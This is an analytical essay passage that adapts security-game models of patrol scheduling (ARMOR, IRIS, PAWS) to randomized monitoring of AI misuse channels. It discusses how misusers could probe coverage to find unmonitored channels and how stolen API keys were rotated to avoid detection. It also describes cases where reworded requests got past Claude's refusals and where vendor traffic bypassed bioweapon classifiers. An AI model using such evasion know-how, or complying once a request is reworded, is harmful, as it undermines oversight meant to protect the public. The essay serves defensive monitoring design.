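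Officials who used the systems spoke well of them. An assistant chief of the airport police told a congressional committee that the airport was safer than it had been eighteen months earlier, partly because of ARMOR. The Federal Air Marshal Service evaluated IRIS internally and found that it met its requirements, but released no details. These officials can judge whether a schedule is practical, but they are less able to judge whether it prevents attacks, since they see almost none.

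### Arrests, seizures and rare attacks

The airport police detected four drug offences at checkpoints in the fifteen months before ARMOR and 30 in 2008, its first full year. They also found more guns. In January 2009 they recorded seven violations, all involving firearms, one of which involved 22 weapons. By that month, they had inspected 285,589 vehicles at checkpoints scheduled by ARMOR.

Jain and colleagues caution that the number of checkpoints varied over the period. If the police ran many more in 2008, they would have found more drugs under almost any schedule. A fairer comparison would use finds per vehicle inspected. The Coast Guard also reported more illicit activity in ports after it adopted PROTECT, and it had not added any resources. But crime might have increased, or crews might have searched more carefully because they had a new system.

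Counts like these are hard to interpret even when the amount of patrolling stays the same. Better patrols catch a larger share of the smugglers who come, but they also deter some from coming, which leaves fewer to catch. A drug courier is also a poor stand-in for the terrorist whose payoffs the experts estimated, because the courier has no reason to prefer a crowded terminal.

Measuring deterrence directly requires knowing how many attacks security prevented, which Taylor and colleagues (2010) call "a generally unmeasurable counterfactual". If an airport would normally suffer one serious attack every 20 years, and better patrols halved that rate (both figures are invented), the chance of ten years without an attack would rise from 61% to 78%, so a decade without one is only weak evidence that the patrols work. An analyst would need about 60 years without an attack to reject the old rate at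 the usual 5% significance level. Even if the patrols had halved the rate, the chance of going 60 years without an attack would be only 22%.

Jain and colleagues considered alternating the old and new schedules for six months to a year, but decided that such a study would not work. The economy, the number of travellers and the number of attackers would all have to remain constant. Attackers who watch for months before acting would also see a mixture of the two policies, and might respond differently from how they would to either alone.

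Fare evasion and poaching happen often enough to avoid tiny samples. If inspectors checked 2,000 riders a day and 5% had no ticket, they would find about 100 evaders a day. If a policy halved evasion, the drop would be detectable within days. Rangers at Murchison Falls remove more than a thousand snares a year.

### Trials on the Metro and in wildlife parks

The first schedules for the Los Angeles Metro failed because officers could not follow them. Trains ran late and passengers had medical emergencies, and an officer who missed one train could no longer carry out the rest of the plan. The researchers replaced the fixed timetable with a Markov decision process, which specifies the best next step for every place and time at which an officer might be, so an officer who is interrupted can continue from wherever they are.

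*AI for Social Impact* reports that in a 21-day controlled trial in 2013, the revised version led to significantly more captures, warnings and recorded violations than the department's usual approach. This is better evidence than the airport's arrest figures because the trial directly compared two policies against people who were actually trying to avoid paying.

The trial measured how many evaders the officers caught. It did not establish how many riders would buy a ticket because they expected an inspection, and ticket sales are the other part of the department's income. The trial also lasted only three weeks, which gave riders little time to notice a new pattern. Sending officers wherever evasion is high can raise captures for a while, even if riders later learn to avoid those places. A longer trial could have tested whether the advantage lasted after riders adapted.

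In the first of several field tests of PAWS, rangers at Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda spent a month in two rarely patrolled areas that the software had flagged as likely poaching hotspots. They found three sets of snares, a better result than in 91% of earlier months. In *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019) consider the test inconclusive because it had no control group.

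The next test lasted eight months and covered 27 areas predicted to be either high or low risk. Rangers found ten times as many snares per kilometre walked in the high-risk areas as in the low-risk ones. Xu and colleagues find this more convincing, but note that only 9% of the areas in the test were high-risk.

They then ran larger tests in areas of high, medium and low predicted risk at Murchison Falls and at Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. At Murchison Falls they did not tell rangers an area's risk class, which matters because rangers who expect to find snares may search more thoroughly. Over five months, the rangers there found signs of poaching in 38 squares. At Srepok, where 72 rangers cover 4,300 square kilometres, rangers removed more than 1,000 snares in one month. Xu and colleagues conclude that the predictions work in parks with quite different conditions. The Srepok total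 alone does not show this, since rangers might also have found many snares on their usual routes.

These trials tested the predictions in PAWS, not its game-theoretic part. The tenfold difference between high- and low-risk areas shows that the predictive model can identify where snares are. It does not show whether the model's choices are better than those of experienced rangers, or whether poachers move once patrols increase.

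Xu and colleagues also had to allow for well-hidden snares that rangers missed. A square with no recorded poaching may be safe or may just have had few patrols. In the data, the share of squares with recorded poaching rose with the distance that rangers had patrolled there. Xu and colleagues therefore trained several models, each with a different cut-off for how much patrolling a square needed before a record of no poaching was included, and combined the results. They also measured each prediction's uncertainty, because rangers prefer patrols on which they can be fairly sure of finding something. They calculated that planning with this uncertainty in mind would increase the number of snares detected by 30% on average.

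### Where the $100 million comes from

The claim that security games have saved the US government more than $100 million, which Kim and colleagues repeat, appears to rest on benefit-cost studies by CREATE, a research centre at the University of Southern California. von Winterfeldt, Rose and colleagues (2022), in *Centers of Excellence Landscape III*, list the results for three of the systems:

| System | Cost | Median net benefit | Main source of the benefit |
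|---|---|---|---|
| ARMOR | $1.1 million | $29.0 million | Saved labour |
| PROTECT | $0.7 million | $35.5 million | Estimated reduction in vulnerability |
| IRIS | $1.8 million | $529.8 million | Estimated increase in security |

IRIS accounts for 89% of the $594 million total, so the claim depends on how CREATE valued IRIS. ARMOR and PROTECT together come to less than $65 million.

ARMOR's benefit is nearly all wages. Maya (2019), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis of Tools, Technologies, and Knowledge Products (TTKPs)*, assumes that the police needed four teams before ARMOR and two afterwards. Halving the teams saves $2.70 million a year at regular pay or $4.04 million at overtime rates. With overtime at 25%, the annual benefit is:

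labour saved = 0.75 × $2.70 million + 0.25 × $4.04 million = $3.03 million

extra drug and weapon seizures = $0.145 million

total = $3.18 million

Labour makes up 95% of this benefit. Maya's slide values 15 extra drug seizures at $1,000 each as $130,000, which cannot be right, but the mistake affects less than 4% of the total. Over ten years the benefit comes to $31.8 million before costs, none of it from preventing attacks.

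The calculation assumes that two teams with ARMOR provide the same security as four teams without it. This assumption resembles the simulation result that three dog teams did better than six, but nobody has been able to check it against real attacks. The saving went to the Los Angeles airport police, which is not part of the federal government.

IRIS required a different method. Farrow and von Winterfeldt (2020), in *Retrospective Benefit–Cost Analysis of Security-Enhancing and Cost-Saving Technologies*, argue that analysts can value a relative increase in security without knowing the absolute level, as long as they assume rationality. The idea seems to be that an agency that rationally spends hundreds of millions of dollars on air marshals must consider the protection worth at least that much. If better scheduling increases the protection by some percentage, that gain is worth a corresponding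 amount. On this reading, the $530 million is the estimated value of additional security rather than extra money for an agency to spend. It equals about eight months of the Air Marshal Service's funding in 2015.

The rationality assumption is open to challenge. Stewart and Mueller (2018) did their own cost-benefit analysis of aviation security and found that air marshals were not worth their cost but dogs were. If the agency was overpaying for marshals, its spending is a poor guide to the value of making them slightly more effective.

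The benefit calculated for PROTECT depends on estimates of the chance of an attack. Thrift and von Winterfeldt (2021), in *Risk-Informed Benefit–Cost Analysis for Homeland Security R&D*, explain how analysts estimated the risk to passenger ferries in New York Harbor. The analysts scaled down worldwide figures for attacks on ferries, used models and expert judgement to estimate the chance that an attempt would succeed, and combined past casualties with passenger numbers to estimate deaths. They then worked out how much that risk would fall with better patrols. This is a reasonable way to make a decision with little data, but it does not measure how many attacks the patrols prevented.

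CREATE was also evaluating its own work, since ARMOR and PROTECT were developed at the same centre. It found that benefits exceeded costs for all 25 research products it assessed for the Department of Homeland Security. Maya notes that an earlier group of ten was not a representative selection. Von Winterfeldt and colleagues report favourable peer reviews and describe the results as order-of-magnitude estimates. At that level of precision, ARMOR was probably worth its cost of about $1 million, since even a small reduction in staffing would have covered it. The evidence does not support treating the larger sum as cash saved or damage avoided.

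### What auditors found

GAO's *Federal Air Marshal Service* (2016), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, confirms that the Service used IRIS for international flights. According to the report, officials met quarterly to set the share of flights to cover for each country and airport. They then selected particular flights, and only then used IRIS to make the coverage less predictable.

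GAO criticised the earlier decisions. The Service had divided its annual resources between domestic and international flights according to its travel budget and the number of marshals, without considering risk. It had chosen its domestic focus areas by consulting 30 experts instead of carrying out a risk assessment. It had not recorded why it chose its international destinations, so nobody outside the Service could check its reasoning.

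A good random schedule cannot correct a poor allocation at a higher level. An AI operator that first split its budget equally among text, images and audio would still have the high w of the uniform split, however carefully it randomised within each channel.

GAO also objected that the Service combined performance results from 11 categories into one coverage score, which could hide a shortfall in any of them. Sherman (2024), in *Federal Air Marshal Service*, told Congress that the Service began reporting the categories separately in 2017. In 2018 the Service stopped setting annual targets for domestic and international flights, so GAO closed, as no longer valid, its recommendation to base those targets on risk.

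GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found that the TSA had data on how well its passenger screening and explosives-detection dogs worked, but none on whether air marshals deterred attacks. The marshals cost about $800 million a year, and officials described deterrence as one of the marshals' main contributions. Between 2018 and 2021 the TSA studied how attackers might change targets if security were more visible, more frequent or harder to predict. GAO accepted this as sufficient, although its summary doesn't estimate how many attacks the marshals deter.

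The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security had more basic doubts, and identified limitations in the marshals' contribution to aviation security (DHS OIG 2017). *FAMS' Contribution to International Flight Security is Questionable* (DHS OIG 2018) examined whether marshals could stop someone from using a homemade bomb in flight, and found vulnerabilities. The details are secret. If marshals on board often could not stop a bomb, the detection rate d would be low, and better scheduling would help little. These audits cover the marshals' work as a whole, so they are not evidence that IRIS schedules badly.

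Last-minute assignments also disrupt planned schedules. In March 2018 the Service expanded its coverage of certain high-risk missions, which it typically learns of 72 hours in advance, and HSToday reports that the Service changed marshals' schedules to accommodate them. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2020) reports that marshals in all six field offices GAO visited raised health concerns, including lack of sleep. By August 2024 the Service had designed a report comparing actual shifts and rest periods with its guidelines, but had not produced it regularly or given it to its leaders. FEDagent's *TSA Not Assessing Risk When Sending Air Marshals to Border* reports that the TSA has also temporarily sent marshals to the Mexican border without studying the effect on flight security.

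Public information about whether the systems are still in use is incomplete. The airport police used ARMOR for about ten years, with a commercial upgrade in 2014. *AI for Social Impact* described IRIS as still deployed in January 2020, but Sherman's 2024 testimony does not mention it. The 2020 overview also leaves GUARDS out when it covers airport and transport security projects, which suggests that the national rollout did not happen. PAWS had the best prospects of wide use because its developers were adding it to SMART, the record-keeping software that more than 800 protected areas use.

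### Running a random schedule for AI monitoring

An AI operator that treated every combination of 40 file types and five traffic streams as a separate channel would have to estimate 800 payoffs for 200 channels. If it scored file types and streams separately, as IRIS does with flights, it would need only 180 scores for 45 items. Staff could then correct the scores for individual combinations, such as a file type that is dangerous only when it comes through the developer interface.

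The scores don't have to be exact. If the operator values images at 8 in the three-channel example when they are really worth 9 to the attacker, its coverage of 0.444 leaves the attacker a return of 5.00 on images, compared with 4.74 if it had used the correct value. An 11% error in the value raises w by about 6%. Leaving out a valuable channel would be much worse. The operator should also record why it chose each score, so that someone can revise it when, for example, the model gets better at reading images.

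Schedules have to fit the way people already work. Airport police accepted ARMOR more readily because it produced spreadsheets, which they were used to. They reacted badly to an early version that planned dog patrols in minute detail, and preferred one that left them room to respond to events. Reviewers also get interrupted, for example by an urgent case that takes all afternoon. If each reviewer has a fixed list for the day, the items at the end may go unread, and coverage of those channels falls without anyone deciding to reduce it. Software can avoid this by drawing the next item at random whenever a reviewer becomes free, much as the revised Metro plan gave officers a next step from wherever they were.

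Supervisors will sometimes have information that is not in the model, so they need a way to override it. But each override takes capacity from another channel. Suppose an incident on text leads a supervisor to move one in five image inspections to text. Coverage on images falls from 0.444 to 0.356, and the attacker's best return rises from 4.44 to 5.16. The software could show the attacker's new best return before the supervisor confirms the change, as ARMOR warned officers about unusual checkpoints. It could also make overrides expire after a day or two, so that a response to one incident does not become permanent.

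For common abuse such as spam or petty fraud, an operator can run a controlled trial like the one possible on the Metro. It can randomly assign accounts to two inspection policies, then thoroughly check a small random sample from each group to compare how much abuse gets through. The trial should run long enough for attackers to adapt. For attempts to build weapons, the operator is in the same position as the airport. It can measure coverage and detection by sending its own test attacks through each channel, but it would learn very little about deterrence from a year without a known disaster.

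## What attackers see, how they choose, and when they go elsewhere

Monitoring can deter people only if they know or suspect something about it. Tambe and colleagues assume an attacker who has learned how well each target is covered. Someone misusing an AI system sees much less of its monitoring, may not compare channels, and can often take the request to another system.

### What the operator gains from being observed

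In the zero-sum version of the three-channel example, attackers expect 4.44 with a budget of 1, whether or not they can see the coverage. Visibility matters when the operator's losses differ from the attacker's gains, such as when the operator loses 6 from a successful attack on text, 20 on images and 1 on audio. If attackers can see the coverage, the operator can set it so that text is slightly the better choice for them, and lose about 2.7 per attack.

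If attackers can't see the coverage, that small adjustment has no effect on them. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, give a formula for how they would then behave in a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. Attackers divide themselves between text and images so that extra coverage would save the operator the same amount on either:

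share on text × 6 = share on images × 20

This puts 77% of attacks on text and 23% on images, and the operator loses 0.77 × 2.67 + 0.23 × 11.1 = 4.6 per attack. Coverage is almost identical in the two cases, so the operator gains the 1.9 difference from being observed.

The same split works in both cases because the best commitment is also a Nash strategy. Korzhyk and colleagues prove this under two conditions.

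1. The defender's Nash strategies are exactly those that push the attacker's best return, w, as low as possible. To show this, they rescale the probability of an attack on each target, which turns the game into a zero-sum one without changing which coverage the defender prefers.

2. The best commitment also pushes w as low as possible. If it didn't, the defender could raise coverage a little on every target that ties for the attacker's best return. The attacker would still choose among those targets, and the defender would do better on all of them, so the original commitment could not have been the best.

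They also show that if the game has several Nash equilibria, the defender can use the strategy from any of them without having to guess which one the attacker is playing.

One condition is that a resource that can cover several targets at once can also cover only some of them. In a counterexample, one guard can protect either of two pairs of targets, and the attacker is only interested in the first pair. If the attacker is watching, the defender covers each pair half the time, because covering the first pair more often would drive the attacker to the more harmful target in it. If the attacker isn't watching, guarding the second pair is pointless. Air marshals fail this condition because they have to fly the return leg. A reviewer can meet it by reading a session's text and skipping its images, although a reviewer who happened to see an abusive image would be unlikely to ignore it. In computer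 experiments, the best commitment was still a Nash strategy in nearly all the games that failed the condition.

The other condition is that the attacker strikes only one target. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with one guard, two simultaneous attacks and three targets. The defender loses 11 if the most sensitive target is attacked without a guard and 10 if it is guarded. An attack on either of the other targets loses the defender 3 without a guard and nothing with one. If the attackers are watching, the defender spends two-thirds of the guard's time on the sensitive target, purely to send both attacks to the other two. A guard there prevents almost no damage, so the defender should divide the guard's time between the other two targets when the attackers aren't watching. An operator that concentrates reviewers on its most dangerous channel mainly to deter attackers therefore needs them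 to know that the reviewers are there.

As Korzhyk and colleagues point out, an attacker who cannot see the coverage has to know the defender's payoffs to play a Nash equilibrium, whereas one who can see it needs to know only their own. A misuser who cannot see the coverage is more likely to guess. Guessing is harmless to the operator in the zero-sum game, but with unequal losses the operator would lose 11.1 per attack if every misuser happened to send images.

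### What a misuser can find out

Someone planning an attack on an airport can count checkpoints for months at no cost and with little risk. A misuser can read what the operator publishes and send requests to see which ones fail. Published documents describe types of monitor and occasionally disclose a gap. For example, OpenAI has disclosed that its monitor for misaligned actions does not run on an older interface and that it has not tested its new image classifier on video. But the documents don't give the share of attacks that the operator inspects on each channel, which a misuser needs to know.

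An attacker who gets a refusal may not know whether the model declined because of its training or a classifier blocked the answer. An answer that gets through may have escaped inspection, may have passed it, or may be waiting for an overnight check. Even if every inspected request were blocked immediately and no others were, an attacker would need roughly 310 test requests on each channel to distinguish coverage of 0.556 on text from 0.444 on images with reasonable confidence.

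Finding an unmonitored channel is much easier. If audio had the same coverage as images, five prohibited requests in a row would get through only about 5% of the time, so a misuser who succeeds five times can be fairly sure that nobody is checking. In the three-channel example, this discovery does no harm because a misuser gains less from audio than from the other channels, even when audio is unmonitored. It would do a lot of harm if the operator had underestimated audio's value to misusers. Operators therefore gain more from monitoring every valuable channel than from hiding their exact coverage percentages.

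Misusers can also learn from each other. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations the company disrupted, mentions an actor in an influence operation who was preparing a course on the workflow. A state security bureau in China used Claude to write an internal manual on AI in surveillance work. Through such a manual, a whole office could learn what one person found out from hundreds of test requests, though the operator may change its monitoring coverage before anyone reads it.

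### How people choose in laboratory games

The basic model assumes that attackers always pick the channel with the highest return. Quantal response, a model from behavioural economics, assumes that they pick better options more often but make mistakes, especially when the options are close. If U is the attacker's expected return on a channel, then

chance of choosing a channel = e^(λU) / sum of e^(λU) over all channels

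The parameter λ measures how sensitive the attacker is to differences in return. At λ = 0 the attacker chooses at random, and as λ grows the attacker approaches perfect rationality. With returns of 4.44 on text, 4.44 on images and 4 on audio, the unwatched audio channel draws 24% of attacks at λ = 1 and about 5% at λ = 5. Doubling every return has the same effect as doubling λ.

*Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013) tested the model with an online game based on Los Angeles airport. Players saw eight gates and knew that three were guarded. For each gate, the screen showed the probability of a guard, the reward for opening it safely and the penalty for getting caught. One gate had a 59% chance of a guard, a reward of 8 and a penalty of 3, so opening it was worth 1.5 points on average.

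The players were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. In the main experiment, at least 80 people played each version of the game, and each person played 40 versions and learned the results only at the end. They received 50 cents plus a bonus of one cent per point, which averaged $1.45. In six of the seven sets of payoffs, guards placed on the assumption of quantal response protected the gates significantly better than guards placed for a perfectly rational attacker.

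Between 67% and 73% of players' choices went to a gate other than the one predicted by the perfect rationality model. The quantal response model gives the same gate the highest probability, so it was wrong just as often about individual choices, but it better predicted how the whole group's choices would be spread across the gates. On a measure of the distance between predicted and actual choices, where zero is a perfect match, it scored about 0.22 on payoffs it had not been fitted to, against 0.76 for perfect rationality. In one version, a gate offered a reward of only 1 and a penalty of 10. Two rival methods left it almost unguarded because no sensible attacker would open it, but about one player in ten did.

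Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, went further with 547 people and 11,102 games. They suspected that players don't calculate expected returns and instead weigh up the numbers on the screen separately. Their subjective-utility model replaces U with a weighted sum, and sets λ to 1:

subjective utility = −9.85 × coverage + 0.37 × reward + 0.15 × penalty

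(The penalty is a negative number.) Adding a probability to a payoff described people's choices better, although it makes little sense as arithmetic. Nguyen and colleagues fitted the weights to 33 players and then tested them on 100 other sets of payoffs. The predicted pattern of choices was statistically consistent with the real one in 51% of those sets, compared with 8% for ordinary quantal response.

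The researchers also recruited 27 experts who had served in an elite Israeli intelligence unit. The experts were somewhat more rational than the online workers, with a fitted λ of 0.91 against 0.77. Guards placed using the subjective-utility model still did better than guards placed for a perfectly rational attacker in all 22 sets of payoffs, and significantly better in 19. The model's weights carried over less well to a larger game with 24 targets. In 22 cases, the subjective-utility strategy significantly beat a cautious method that doesn't rely on predicting attackers' behavior 8 times and lost to it 3 times. After the researchers refitted the weights to the larger game, it won 11 times and lost once.

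Applied to the three channels, the models disagree about audio:

| Model of the attacker | Text | Images | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | tied with images | tied with text | 0% |
| Quantal response, λ = 0.76 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| Quantal response, λ = 5 | 47% | 47% | 5% |
| Subjective utility, online workers' weights | 4% | 5% | 91% |
| Subjective utility, experts' weights | 5% | 6% | 89% |

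The last two rows assume that people react to a coverage of zero as strongly, point for point, as they do to the coverages in the game. If they do, a visibly unwatched channel attracts nearly everyone, even though its reward is smaller. People misusing an AI system aren't shown the coverage, so the effect is probably much weaker for them, but an operator that announced it was not monitoring audio might see a similar effect.

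In the zero-sum game, the operator can mostly ignore the disagreement. No channel returns more than w to the attacker, so a mistaken attacker gains less than a perfect one. At λ = 1 the mistaken attacker's average return is 4.34, and recalculating the coverage for such an attacker would lower that return by less than 0.1%.

With losses of 6, 20 and 1, attackers' mistakes matter much more. The operator was relying on attackers' slight preference for text to keep them away from images, but an attacker at λ = 1 barely acts on a preference that small. When the operator moves 0.01 of coverage from text to images, as before, this attacker still chooses images 35% of the time, and the loss is 5.1 per attack instead of 2.7. The operator does better by strengthening the preference, with coverage of 0.42 on text and 0.58 on images. It then loses 3.5 per attack whether attackers are this careless or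 perfectly rational. The Coast Guard's PROTECT system uses quantal response for the same reason.

Yang and colleagues also tried prospect theory, in which people give too much weight to small probabilities and mind losses more than they enjoy gains. It usually led to worse protection than quantal response. *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* found that combining prospect theory with the subjective-utility model improved predictions, but that people distorted probabilities differently from how prospect theory predicts. An operator could fit any of these models to its own misusers if it knew which channels they had chosen and what they had known at the time.

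### What threat reports record

Developers' reports on misuse rarely contain that information. Anthropic's report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 and sorts them by type of harm and by actor, so readers can't work out how many requests arrived as text, images or files. The company also selected the most notable and novel cases from those it had detected. Attacks on a channel without effective monitoring would be the least likely to appear.

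The report also describes two cases in which attackers sent requests through other customers' streams of traffic. A hacktivist who targeted European political parties ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use the model. A custom tool rotated requests among the keys to blend them in with the owners' traffic. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group, which steals data and demands payment, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

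These people chose a route, and one benefit was avoiding detection. But Anthropic also lists the resale value of stolen keys and the fact that someone else pays for the computing. A thief who wanted only free computing would have behaved in much the same way, so the cases don't show how strongly misusers respond to monitoring.

When Claude refused, several actors kept using text and changed the wording. The operator of an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia negotiated milder wording after Claude identified a document as political defamation. In an operation in the Central African Republic, Claude objected to scoring journalists' work by its politics, so the user gave the criteria neutral names and continued. Claude refused to write a report for a user linked to the Chinese security services, but the user asked again and obtained guidance that named ten private citizens to target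 for "control". Rewording takes a few seconds and worked in all three cases, so these users had little reason to try another channel.

Combs, in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, highlights another case from the report, a request for help with a grant application to study the chikungunya virus. The request's stated purpose was the disguise, and Anthropic became suspicious partly because of the institution behind it. More inspection of images or audio would not have helped.

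Sometimes the task determines the channel. A man in Bangladesh who ran a fake news operation had Claude write about 1,500 prompts for images. Claude can't generate images, and Anthropic thinks he probably took the prompts to other models. The mass misuse of Grok's image editing around January 2026 is a clearer example. People used xAI's model to turn photographs of real people into sexualised pictures. This requires a photograph as input, so they had to use the image channel. We can't tell from this episode whether they would have switched if xAI had inspected images more often. In our model of the attacker, the other channels had a value close to zero for them.

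Misusers' choice of model looks more like a response to monitoring. Apart from a case of illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), all the misuse in the report involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than Fable or Mythos, which have stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Misusers may have avoided Fable and Mythos because of those safeguards, but they may also have preferred cheaper models, or have tried Fable and given up before doing anything Anthropic would count as an operation.

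The best allocation depends heavily on whether misusers choose their channel or follow habit. Suppose some attackers always type and the rest use whichever channel gains them the most. If the operator puts its whole budget of 1 on text, the typists gain nothing and the others gain 8 from images. This gives a lower average loss than the optimal split when typists account for more than 44% of attacks. At 80%, the average loss is 1.6, compared with 4.44 for the optimal split.

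The calculation should count harm as well as people, which weakens the apparent case for assigning reviewers according to last month's incidents. If each success by an adaptable attacker does ten times as much damage as one by a typist, the typists account for only 29% of the potential harm even when they make 80% of the attempts, and the optimal split is again better than following last month's incidents. The skilled and persistent misusers Anthropic worries about most are also the most likely to adapt.

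An operator could measure this by changing coverage and watching where attacks go. Suppose it raises coverage on images by 0.1 and leaves text coverage unchanged, which lowers the attacker's return on images by 0.8. At λ = 1, the ratio of image attacks to text attacks should fall by 55%. If misusers act out of habit or can't tell that anything has changed, the ratio will stay the same. The operator would have to count attacks in a random sample that it checks at a constant rate, because heavier inspection of images would otherwise turn up more image attacks and hide the fall.

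### Leaving for another system

An attacker who dislikes the odds on every channel can leave. Suppose that an open-weight model is worth 3 to the attacker. To make leaving the better choice, the operator has to bring the return on all three channels down to 3:

budget = (1 − 3/10) + (1 − 3/8) + (1 − 3/4) = 0.7 + 0.625 + 0.25 = 1.575

Any more inspection has no effect on this attacker, who has already gone. The budget needed depends on how good the alternative is:

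| Value of the outside option | Budget that sends the attacker there |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.05 |
| 3 | 1.575 |
| 4 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.875 |

As open-weight models improve, less monitoring is enough to drive misusers to them, and misusers achieve more once they switch. An operator that judged its monitoring by the amount of abuse on its own system would see steady progress while total harm rose.

At a budget of 1, the attacker stays and gains 4.44, and the operator loses the same amount. At 1.575, the attacker goes elsewhere and still gains 3, while the operator loses nothing. If harm to the public is proportional to what attackers gain, about two-thirds of the harm the operator eliminated from its own system reappears elsewhere. The operator also loses the chance to catch the attacker, because it can ban an account, warn the victims and pass evidence to the authorities only while the attacker is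 still using its system.

The threshold is also less sharp than it looks in the table. At a budget of 1.575, all four options return 3, and an attacker who follows quantal response picks each a quarter of the time. At λ = 5, the operator needs a budget of 1.89 to send 90% of attacks elsewhere. At λ = 1, 13% of attacks would stay on the operator's channels even with complete coverage, though all of them would fail. A weak detector can make the threshold unreachable. If inspection catches only 60% of attacks on images, attacking through images always returns at least 3.2, and an attacker whose alternative is worth 3 has no reason to leave.

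The clearest example of an outside option in Anthropic's report comes from Mali, where a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform covers roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three mobile networks. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, which interrupted the design work but could not affect the platform already in use, because it runs on local models. Claude was more useful to the consultant than a local model for engineering, but a local model was good enough for writing reports on the people under surveillance. A single project can therefore have a different outside option at each stage.

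Some misusers will go to considerable trouble to get a stronger model. A Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days in a failed attempt to reach an unreleased version of Claude. An ordinary open-weight model would be a poor substitute for someone with that aim. Other misusers use several companies' systems. Anthropic found a political campaign in Kenya after OpenAI passed on a tip about repeat offenders on OpenAI's platform, although it is unclear from the report whether the campaign moved to Claude because of a ban or had used both companies' systems all along.

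In a November 2026 blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (covered in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to freely available hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". This is good evidence that alternatives to monitored systems exist, but weaker evidence that monitoring drove attackers to them, because the rise could consist of new attackers who had never tried a monitored system.

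The operator can't monitor attackers who run an open model, but it can often still inspect the requests of those who buy resold access, because they are using its system under another customer's name. Resellers don't always provide the model they advertise. One group that Anthropic investigated advertised cheap access to Claude, sent its customers' requests to a different model, and stole their Claude credentials to sell to other resellers.

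Resale mainly weakens the penalty for getting caught. In the three-channel example, the threat of losing an account worth 2 lowered the attacker's best return from 4.44 to 3.71. When the operator shuts down a stolen key, the customer who owned it bears the loss, and the attacker moves on to the next key. If keys are cheap enough, the return goes back to 4.44.

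## Knowing which channels exist and how weak each is

In the game, the list of channels and their values are given. A real operator has to work them out, and mistakes can have serious consequences.

Suppose the operator in the three-channel example still values audio at 4, but the model has become much better at understanding speech, so audio is now worth 9 to the attacker. With a budget of 1, the operator covers text and images and leaves audio unmonitored, so the attacker uses audio and gains 9. With the correct value, the operator would set coverage to 0.405 on text, 0.256 on images and 0.339 on audio, which would limit the attacker's best return, w, to 5.95. Covering all three channels equally would also have been better than leaving audio unmonitored, with a w of 6.67.

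Overestimating a channel does about half as much damage as underestimating it. If audio is worth 4 and the operator believes it is worth 9, w is 5.95 instead of the 4.44 possible with the correct value. The damage is smaller because the other channels lose only a little coverage, whereas an underestimated channel can be left with none.

A larger budget reduces the damage from a wrong value. At a budget of 1.5, the operator that values audio at 4 gives it some coverage, and the attacker's return there falls to 7.1. But a channel missing from the list gets no coverage at any budget.

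### Anthropic's unscreened vendor traffic

For eleven months, Anthropic missed a channel of this kind: traffic from the contractors who judge its models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the company's August 2026 disclosure. In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons, but until April 2026 those classifiers did not run on any traffic from its human-feedback platforms. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms, and they produced around 133 million exchanges.

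The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both blocking and logging for this traffic. Without the logs, nobody could find a suspicious exchange later without going back to the raw transcripts. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many vendors' screening was too weak to stop even an attacker with few resources. Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors, for example as a red-teamer (someone paid to try to make the model misbehave).

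To find out whether anyone had done so, Anthropic ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every message people sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clear misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

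The review is less reassuring about the red-teaming transcripts, where an attacker hired as a red-teamer would appear. If 35 of the 378 had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about one time in twenty. The review's result also depends on how many harmful transcripts Sonnet 5 failed to flag.

In February 2026, while the gap was still open, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of its models helping someone make known types of chemical or biological weapon as "very low but not negligible". The protections it listed included the real-time classifiers and manual vetting of users who were exempt from them. It did not consider the human-feedback platforms. In August, Anthropic changed the February rating to low. (It also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models to low, but that was because of incidents in cybersecurity tests.)

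Since the review found no clear misuse, the higher rating mainly reflects doubt about what else Anthropic might have missed. The company wrote that the discovery implied an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that this is the right concern. He adds that if someone claimed to have got past the classifiers, there would be a good chance they had avoided them entirely instead of finding a jailbreak.

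In a similar case, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, running without the blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes.

An operator can look for missing streams by comparing the number of exchanges its models answered with the number its classifiers scored. The vendor traffic averaged about 400,000 exchanges a day, so the counts would have differed by roughly that much. The first count has to come from a system that an exemption can't switch off, such as compute usage records.

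### Test attacks with text and images

An operator can estimate how weak each listed channel is by sending test attacks through it. In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) used 363 scenarios involving illegal activities, unethical behaviour or disinformation. Experienced red-teamers had written a text-only version of each scenario and a version with text and an image, using the same strategy in both. Translators then put all of them into Mexican Spanish.

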